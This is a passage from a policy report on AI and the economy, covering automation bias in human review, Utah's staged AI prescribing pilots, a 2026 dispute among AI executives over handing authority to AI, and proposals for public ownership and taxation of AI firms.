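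Experiments give good reason to worry that people will follow AI advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, advice from a language model on six cases. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 85%, and those who received errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

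People may supervise better AI systems less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. This is a problem for any law that relies on the same reviewers while the systems improve every few months.

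Other studies are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. This counts against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines, though they could still defer too much to algorithms and experts alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff had other information about each family and real discretion over what to do, and they were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones.

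The largest review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped where people were better than AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse where AI was better.

The argument that human review improves accuracy will weaken as AI improves. The remaining argument is the political one that someone answerable to the public should be able to refuse, explain or change a decision. That ability may justify losing some accuracy when deciding who gets benefits, but much less when reading a scan for cancer.

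### How review differs from a signature

The American health insurer Cigna illustrates how little review a human signature may involve. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed this account. California responded to such practices with a law that lets insurers automate approvals but requires a licensed clinician to decide any refusal based on medical need. This restricts AI where mistakes would do the most harm, without delaying approvals.

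Courts can sometimes tell when a person has only signed off on a decision made by software. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications they had.

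To review a decision properly, a person needs the original evidence, enough time to read it, the skill to judge it and the authority to change the result without being penalised. Time is the easiest of these to check. At ten minutes a case, an agency that takes 20,000 decisions a week would need about 90 full-time reviewers. If it employed only one, that person would have less than seven seconds a case, regardless of the agency's policy on review.

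The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch is more informative than the share of decisions they overturn. If reviewers overturn 1% of decisions, the system may be excellent or they may not be paying attention. An agency can test them by secretly adding cases with known mistakes. Suppose 3% of a system's decisions are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors, roughly 0.3% of decisions will still be wrong after review, but if they catch 20%, roughly 2.4% will be. A law that required agencies to publish the share of planted errors caught would do more than one that required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green similarly wants agencies to prove that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

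### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a middle course in which it widens an AI system's authority in stages. State and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In 2024, the legislature created the power to grant such waivers, but it doesn't vote on each one. The state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must both agree, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

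In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription, choosing from a short list of creams and gels. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out its stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
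| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Beyond the 500th | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None stated |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A serious adverse event or major system failure immediately returns the pilot to full human review, and the state may end any agreement at any time for any reason. Companies have no property right to participate, so they can't demand compensation. Each agreement covers one company and one product for at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

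The targets vary with the risk. Legion Health, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state also tightened a rule for Doctronic, the first company to renew prescriptions this way, after its pilot began. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, so that its AI can't gain authority over rarer drugs based on its record with common ones.

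These numbers are small for judging rare harms. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients. This uncertainty matters little for acne cream, but it would matter for heart medicine or decisions about who loses a home. If there are ten mistakes in a month, the 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all of them, though complaints would reveal some.

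Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure too. The mammogram study suggests that doctors who see the AI's proposal before they decide will agree with some of its mistakes, so high agreement could reflect deference. It would be safer to have them write their own prescription first and then compare the two.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board now has a working group that sees new proposals. About three months after launch, there had been no reports of serious safety incidents, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's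 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That office is legally required to audit the pilots, but its mission to foster innovation gives it some reason to want them to succeed.

### The November 2026 dispute over superintelligent AI

AI companies have begun to argue about how far such delegation should go. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

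Mills also quoted remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over life-and-death decisions once society had time to adapt. He also expected that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps using principles derived from human values. That would give AI far more economic power than any loan-scoring system has. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often called for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

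Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if handing over control would be more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from having it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop even some of those uses, for example if they threatened severe job losses. He did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*), and Axios stood by its report.

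Other executives have presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that people will become like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives, though he has also backed technology to enhance human brains.

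Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The accusation has some merit. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wang argued that carefully integrating AI into military command is increasingly essential, while listing meaningful human control over it as an unsolved problem. Castro also observes that the executives may disagree less in practice than their language suggests. All of them lead or work for companies that sell automation.

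Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful in clear cases, but most economic decisions fall between the two. Approving one loan is a task, but a model that approves most of a country's loans influences which businesses open and which neighbourhoods grow, even though nobody voted on its cut-off score. Delegation can therefore turn into government just because more organisations use the same system. A law could require fresh permission whenever a system's share of a type of decision passes a set level, such as a tenth of all mortgage decisions.

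### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Statute required for important automated decisions | Human review of each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Moderate, because it keeps authority with people but leaves profits with owners | Low if reviewers only sign, moderate if agencies test them |
| Time-sensitivity | High, because organisations lose the ability to take decisions back | Moderate to high, because reviewers lose skill and attention |
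| Resistance to evasion | Low if a click avoids it, moderate if scores that others rely on also count | Low without planted errors or minimum review times |
| Need for international agreement | Low for public decisions, moderate for firms that compete abroad | The same |
| Cost if the fear proves wrong | Moderate, from slower services and blocked uses | Moderate, from reviewers' wages and some lost accuracy |
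| Risk of moving power to another holder | Moderate, because ministers and regulators grant the exceptions | Low |

The time-sensitivity score depends mainly on how hard it becomes to stop using a system. Suppose an agency employs 1,000 people to decide 20,000 cases a week. It automates 95% of the work and keeps 50 employees. If a court then finds the system unlawful, those 50 can decide only 1,000 cases a week, and the backlog grows by 19,000 a week. If it takes a year to hire and train replacements, nearly a million people will be waiting for a decision. A judge or minister who knows this will be tempted to leave the system running, even though they have the legal power to stop it.

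A legislature can keep withdrawal practical if it acts before the staff leave. It could require agencies to decide a fixed share of cases without AI, own the records and rules that their systems use, and practise switching the systems off. Keeping 200 of the 1,000 staff would slow the growth of the backlog only from 19,000 to 16,000 cases a week, but those 200 could train others and handle the most urgent cases. These measures cost money every year and look wasteful until something goes wrong. Utah can return its acne pilot to full human review because a few doctors can check 500 patients, but the same promise would be much harder to keep in a system with five million patients and no spare doctors.

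## Public ownership of AI firms and capital accounts for citizens

Rules about who may make a decision leave the profits from automation with the owners of AI firms. Public ownership would give part of those profits to people who own no shares.

A government can let a small group of owners earn the profits from AI and then tax them to pay everyone else (redistribution), or it can spread ownership before the profits arrive, which political theorists call predistribution. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, favour predistribution because the owners may be powerful enough to block redistribution by the time people need it. Timing matters more than the form of the payment, and they accept that even a basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest it.

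Their main American example is the GI Bill of 1944, which helped veterans pay for education, homes and businesses. A fast AI transition would reduce the value of many skills and favour company shares over ordinary houses, so owning shares would probably matter more this time than education or housing.

Suppose Americans own AI firms in the same proportions as they own public stock, using Trammell and Patel's estimates, and a public fund then takes a share of every firm on behalf of all citizens equally. The size of that share greatly affects how concentrated ownership remains.

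| Part held by the fund | Poorer half's share of the firms | Richest 1%'s share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 49% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

### Ways to acquire a stake

A public wealth fund, which holds assets on behalf of a whole population, can buy shares at the market price. The sellers have little reason to object, but taxpayers must fund the purchase. A levy paid in shares costs taxpayers nothing, because each company must issue new shares to the fund for free. The existing owners pay for it, since their shares become a smaller part of the company.

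AI companies could also bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a "Windfall Clause" in 2020. Signing would be cheap because such profits were unlikely. But if the clause applied only above 1% of world output, a company could dominate its own country long before it owed anything. It would now have to earn about $1.2 trillion a year, over seven times what the oil company Saudi Aramco earned in its record year of 2022.

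Companies can also renegotiate such promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26% of the company in exchange, but the public had no vote on the change.

Whichever way a government obtains shares, it can keep them in one fund or divide them among capital accounts that citizens own in their own names.

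### The Sanders bill

The largest proposal of 2026 is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until it held 50% of every class of the company's stock. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and hand them all to the Treasury.

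Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and the levy would then apply only to the AI operations. A company that moved abroad would usually still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if it kept its management and significant business in the United States. Underpaying would raise the levy to 60%.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion, which is enough to do so. But the bill doesn't let the payments depend on selling shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, more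 than the roughly $630 billion that the entire S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American companies, paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Even the full $350 billion would replace only about 2% of what American employees earn.

Sanders's office also argues that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the payments would still lose income.

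The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Talks with the Trump administration

President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, though much smaller ones. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that in June he said sharing AI companies with the public "would be a beautiful thing", while supporters of the idea in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered the administration a 5% stake.

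OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration about a government stake were still "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes, and the shares might go into the government's existing savings accounts for children. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that nobody was sure how a company could legally transfer the shares, and that several people familiar with the talks thought the talks might fail. At the end of July, Trump was still exploring his options.

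Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). A 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of that every year, each person would get about $6 a year. Newsday (2026) reported that Sanders met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but that they remained far apart on how much the public should own.

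OpenAI has also suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its proposals as early and exploratory.

### Capital accounts, a British fund and an AI tax

The United States already has capital accounts for children. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American share indexes. The economic framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay would let more people have such accounts and let the accounts hold more than index funds. The framework says index funds give no stake in AI companies, which is only partly true. Seven large technology companies that have invested heavily in AI make up about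 a third of the S&P 500, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Index funds usually lack shares in developers that have not yet listed on a stock exchange.

The accounts are far too small and slow for a fast AI transition. At a 7% return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,400 in five, and today's workers get nothing. Giving adults accounts with much larger deposits could work faster. Anthropic would wait for unprecedented unemployment before considering wealth funds or shared equity, but by then AI companies would have more to lose from sharing ownership and more money to resist it.

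In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne wants a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help create private value. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) notes that another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the grid, and that Microsoft has received connection dates as late as 2033. A government that can shorten such a wait has something valuable to sell. In a poll Byrne cites, 65% of the British public expected wealthy investors and large companies to get most of the benefits of AI, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly.

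*An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argues that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. One clear advantage of a tax over a gift is that a company can't ask for lighter regulation in return. But a tax paid in cash gives the public ownership only if the government uses the money to buy shares.

### Whether buying early is cheap

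The price of an AI company today already includes investors' hopes of growth. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of public ownership, that the government should buy before these companies become more expensive, since a 10% stake costs $100 billion if a company is worth $1 trillion but $500 billion if it is worth $5 trillion.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion because investors see a 20% chance that it will soon be worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance that it will fail completely. (The example ignores interest.)

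| | Company succeeds | Company fails | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10% now | Pay $100 billion for shares worth $500 billion | Pay $100 billion for nothing | $100 billion |
| Wait, and buy only after success | Pay $500 billion for shares worth $500 billion | Pay nothing | $100 billion |

Both plans cost the same on average and leave the public with 10% of a successful company. Buying early is a bargain only if the government judges the company's chances better than investors do. The stake would be worth $150 billion on average if the true chance of success were 30%, but only $50 billion if it were 10%.

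Buying shares early insures the public. It makes the public $400 billion richer if AI succeeds, when many people may have lost their wages, and $100 billion poorer if AI fails, when most would still have jobs. The government would also avoid having to raise $500 billion later, partly from owners who might by then be able to block the tax. Both are good reasons to buy early even without any expected profit. In the United States, buying early would require borrowing, because the federal government has no surplus to invest, and taxpayers would owe the interest whether or not the shares did well.

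A government could get similar insurance with less money by asking for warrants, which give it the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The right to buy 5% of a company at today's $1 trillion valuation would be worth $200 billion if the company reached $5 trillion, and if the company failed, the government would not use it. The United States received warrants when it guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980, and sold them for $311 million three years later. Warrants would suit Byrne's proposal, since a company could offer them in return for a faster grid connection.

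The share price matters much less for a levy paid in shares, since a 50% levy takes half of a company whatever it is worth. The reason to act early is political. The levy would cost shareholders $500 billion at a $1 trillion valuation and $2.5 trillion at a $5 trillion valuation, so if the company's valuation rises, they would have more reason to fight the levy and more money to do so.

Axios reported in June that investors expected Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Once a company has listed, a wealth fund or ordinary savers can buy its shares gradually at a public price, without the company's consent. But a levy or gift becomes harder, because pension funds and millions of small investors will own some of the shares and may object. A government that wants a levy or a negotiated transfer should therefore probably act before the listing, while one that wants to buy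 can wait.

### Income, votes and payments

A share usually gives its owner both part of the profits and a vote, but the law can separate the two. With non-voting shares, the public would receive income without any say in how the company uses its AI. With a "golden share", the government could veto certain decisions while receiving almost no income.

Sanders wants a public fund to give citizens both a say in AI firms and payments from them. The fund would hold half the votes in every class of shares, including any class that gives founders extra votes, so it could block any decision that needs a majority. Its representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. These aims could conflict with the payments to citizens, because a company that kept workers in jobs AI could do would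 have less money for dividends.

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose four members from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But if one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would write every list. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also weakened similar protections against removal, so a president might be able to replace the commissioners at will.

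Norway keeps its fund much further from company decisions. Parliament sets the rules, the finance ministry is responsible for the fund, and the central bank manages it. The fund invests only abroad and may hold at most 10% of a company's voting shares. It has more than $2 trillion, over $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. The state pays in its oil revenues, including the proceeds of a 78% tax on oil profits, but more than half of the fund's value has come from investment returns. A guideline limits the government's yearly spending from the fund to the fund's expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3%.

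The Norwegian example supports a diversified fund with little control over any one company, which is closer to OpenAI's idea than to Sanders's. It also shows that ownership can influence policy even in a well-run country. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's power to exclude companies on ethical grounds while it reviewed the rules, partly because it feared the fund would have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

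Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and its constitution has protected the fund's principal since 1976. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. In 2017, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the money each year, regardless of the formula in the dividend law. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

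The Sanders bill has the same weakness, because Congress would have to approve the payments each year. A country that wants dependable payments would have to protect both the payments and the fund in its constitution, or give people the shares themselves.

### Political control and favouritism

Critics of these proposals object mostly to the government's role. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the government's shares. Government buyers might also favor a company the government partly owns over a new rival. Zuckerman similarly suspects that a fund could end up protecting AI companies from regulation and competition.

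The federal government already has a large interest in company profits, because it takes 21% of them in tax. A 5% stake would add about four percentage points to its share of pre-tax profits, and a 50% stake would add about 40, so a small stake wouldn't change the government's incentives much. But unlike corporation tax, which applies to every company, a stake gives the government a reason to favour the companies it partly owns. A fund could reduce this problem by holding the same percentage of every AI company, though it would still favour established companies over newer ones.

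There is good evidence that governments use their shares politically. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) gives the example of the General Motors and Chrysler bailout, which exposed both carmakers to lobbying over which factories and dealerships to close. The Treasury sold its last General Motors shares in 2013, but the current AI proposals set no end date for government ownership. Non-voting shares would prevent the government from applying this kind of pressure through a company's board, but a president could still threaten the company with regulation or the loss of contracts.

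The American Action Forum adds that government representatives would sit on the boards of competing AI companies. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from coordinating these companies, but this ban would be hard to enforce because all the representatives would have the same instructions.

Huddleston and DeHaven would rather expand private ownership, and R Street prefers broad taxes. Neither alternative gives the government a vote in company decisions, but private ownership is limited to people who can afford shares. Larger capital accounts would address much of Cato's objection and also reach people without savings.

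A levy might also be unconstitutional. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, whom Huddleston and DeHaven cite, thinks that taking half of a company's stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Congress has broad powers to tax, so a court might accept the levy as a tax. But the levy has no close precedent, and years of litigation seem likely.

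### Effects on investment

A single unexpected levy on existing companies would do little to discourage investment if everyone believed it would never happen again. But the Sanders levy would apply to each new company that passed the $200 million threshold. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 10% of a start-up that will be worth $1 billion if it succeeds. Without the levy, the investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is 10%. With the levy, the stake would be worth only $50 million if the company succeeds, so the chance has to be 20%.

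The levy would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The company must also give the fund an equal number of shares for free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $110 billion. The fund's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion, while the original private owners' part has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. Those owners break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

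That is a severe penalty in an industry that pays for much of its growth by selling shares. Companies could avoid it by borrowing, but the extra debt would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. Congress could remove the penalty by letting new share sales dilute the fund like any other owner, although the fund's stake would then gradually fall below 50%.

### Concentrated risk

A fund that holds only AI companies could lose a lot of money. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some concentration in AI is useful as insurance, because the fund should pay out the most if AI replaces workers. But it should hold many AI companies, since nobody knows which will succeed.

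Even a broad AI fund might not pay out when people need it. If developers compete fiercely, they could earn little even as their AI replaces millions of workers, with most of the gains going to chip makers, landowners or the businesses that use AI. A fund that also invested in those companies and in land would be better insurance.

A public stake in AI companies could add to the risk as well as share it. The Decoder warns that it would give the government a direct incentive to rescue them with public money, as governments rescued banks in 2008. The Sanders bill forbids the fund from paying for bailouts, but a later Congress could fund bailouts with other money.

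### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues object to redistribution through the state, even if the payments are generous. They argue that it makes people depend on the government instead of employers, while a government funded by AI profits comes to depend less on its citizens. Public ownership could therefore prevent companies from becoming too powerful but give the state the same kind of power.

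One reply is that if everyone receives a payment, everyone has a reason to defend it. Alaska's voters defended their dividend in 1999, but the state cut it in half in 2016, even though Alaskans still worked and voted.

Individual accounts would give citizens more security than government payments. A government can reduce a payment by leaving money out of the budget, but to take back shares that citizens own, it would have to seize property from millions of people and defend the seizure in court. Citizens would still depend on the state to enforce their rights, as all owners do, but those rights would be harder for a politician to remove quietly.

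Capital accounts can fail to keep ownership spread out if people sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers for very little, which helped managers and investors accumulate large holdings. A government could let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares. That would keep ownership spread out, but families couldn't draw on these savings in an emergency.

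### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Fund that buys shares | Levy paid in shares | Individual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Low to moderate, because budgets limit its size | High at 50%, low at 5% | Low with today's deposits, high if they receive large stakes |
| Time-sensitivity | Moderate, because insurance has to come before the event | High, especially before companies list | High, because deposits need time to grow |
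| Resistance to evasion | High | Moderate, because companies can borrow instead of issuing shares | High if owners can't sell |
| Need for international agreement | Low, because a fund can buy foreign shares | Moderate, because new companies can start elsewhere | Low |
| Cost if the fear proves wrong | Low to moderate | High, from lost investment | Low to moderate, depending on the deposits |
| Risk of moving power to another holder | Low if it diversifies and has few votes | High if politicians control the votes | Low |

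Only countries with major AI companies can use a levy, which excludes most of the world. Other governments can buy shares abroad, as Norway does, or bargain for warrants when AI companies want their land and electricity.

In the United States, the least risky designs are also the hardest to carry out on a large scale. If the AI industry is worth $14 trillion, buying a tenth of it would cost about $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. A one-time levy of 10%, paid in non-voting shares and divided among individual accounts, would cost the government almost nothing. It would raise the share of the industry owned by the poorer half of the population from 1% to about 6%, but the richest 1% would still own nearly half.

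## Taxes on labour, consumption, rents and AI capital

Governments can also tax AI firms and their owners every year without taking a stake in them. But most governments now rely mainly on taxes on work. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*). A fast AI transition would shrink that revenue just as more people needed public support.

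*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes a two-stage framework for replacing taxes on labour. In the first stage, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should tax consumption. In the second, AI systems absorb much of the output for their own purposes, and governments have to tax AI capital directly.

### Normal returns and rents

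The framework depends on dividing profit into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return that is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, and rent is anything above it. If investors need 5% to build a data centre and it earns 12%, 5 points are normal return and 7 are rent. Taxing the normal return makes some investors build less, but taxing only the rent doesn't, because they still get the 5% they need.

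Rents are hard to distinguish from ordinary returns to risk in a risky industry. Suppose ten start-ups invest $1 billion each, nine fail, and the tenth returns $11 billion. Together they invested $10 billion and got back $11 billion. That 10% return may be no more than investors require to take such a risk, even though the winner's profit looks like an enormous rent on its own. If the government took half of that $10 billion profit, the group would get back only $6 billion, and few people would invest that way again.

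In theory, a cash-flow tax solves this problem by refunding a fixed share of all investment at the start and later taking the same share of all proceeds. At a rate of 50%, the government would refund the ten start-ups $5 billion and take $5.5 billion from the winner. Investors would put in $5 billion of their own money and get back $5.5 billion, so they would still earn 10%. If the winner had returned $30 billion, the government would have collected $15 billion for its $5 billion. The tax therefore falls only on returns above the normal rate. In practice, the government has to pay the losers as readily as it taxes the winners, which Korinek and Lockwood concede is difficult.

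Rents from land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits are easier to identify, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. Monopoly profits from AI could be much larger, unless competition removes them.

### Why taxes on wages run out

Labour-tax revenue as a share of output equals the tax rate multiplied by labour's share of output. A 30% tax raises 18% of output when workers receive 60% of it, and 3% when they receive 10%. Raising the rate helps only up to a point, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. If ε is the percentage by which work increases when the share of pay that people keep rises by 1%, and s is labour's share of output, then the most that any tax rate can raise is

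s / (1 + εs)

as a share of output. With ε at 0.5, this gives:

| Labour's share of output | Revenue from a 30% tax | Rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% of output | 77% | 46% of output |
| 30% | 9% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 3% | 95% | 9.5% |

All US taxes combined currently raise about 25% of GDP. If the labour share fell to 10%, even a tax that took nearly all labour income would raise much less than that.

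Revenue need not fall in absolute terms. If labour's share of income drops from 60% to 20% while output triples, a 30% tax on labour income raises as much as before. The government could still pay for the same services, but its budget would be much smaller relative to the income of AI owners, which matters when the two are in conflict.

### Taxing consumption in the first stage

A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the tax adds 25% to prices, everybody's money buys a fifth less, whether it came from a job or an inheritance. But the tax doesn't penalise people for waiting to spend. Someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 today. If they save the money for 30 years at 5%, it grows to $432 and buys goods worth $346, which is still four fifths of what it would buy without the tax. A 20% tax on investment income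 would instead cut the return to 4% and leave them with $324, a quarter less than without the tax, and the loss grows the longer they save.

For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood find that replacing a tax on the normal return with a consumption tax can make everyone better off. Their proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that relative earning power never changes, so the result is less reliable when many people suddenly lose their careers.

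They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. If the government pays everyone the same amount out of the revenue, the combined system is progressive, because people who spend more pay more tax but get the same payment. Today, the fear of discouraging work keeps tax rates down. Once work matters less, the main limits on tax rates would be evasion and the things people make or do for themselves. Governments might then tax digital services, which they can monitor easily, more heavily than goods that people can trade on a black market.

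A consumption tax does little to limit economic power, however, because it doesn't reach money that owners never spend. An owner with $100 billion who buys $50 million of goods a year would pay about $19 million at the 37.5% rate, or 0.02% of the fortune. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would be efficient in a fully automated economy. But they point out that ownership would still end up completely concentrated. A few people would then decide what the economy builds, even though the tax would help everyone afford what they need.

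### Token, compute and robot taxes

Several proposals would tax the visible parts of the AI economy, such as chips, robots or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Korinek and Lockwood classify these taxes by what they fall on.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | Final use | First |
| Tax on robot or digital services sold to consumers | Final use | First |
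| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Mainly second |
| Robot tax | Productive machines | Mainly second |

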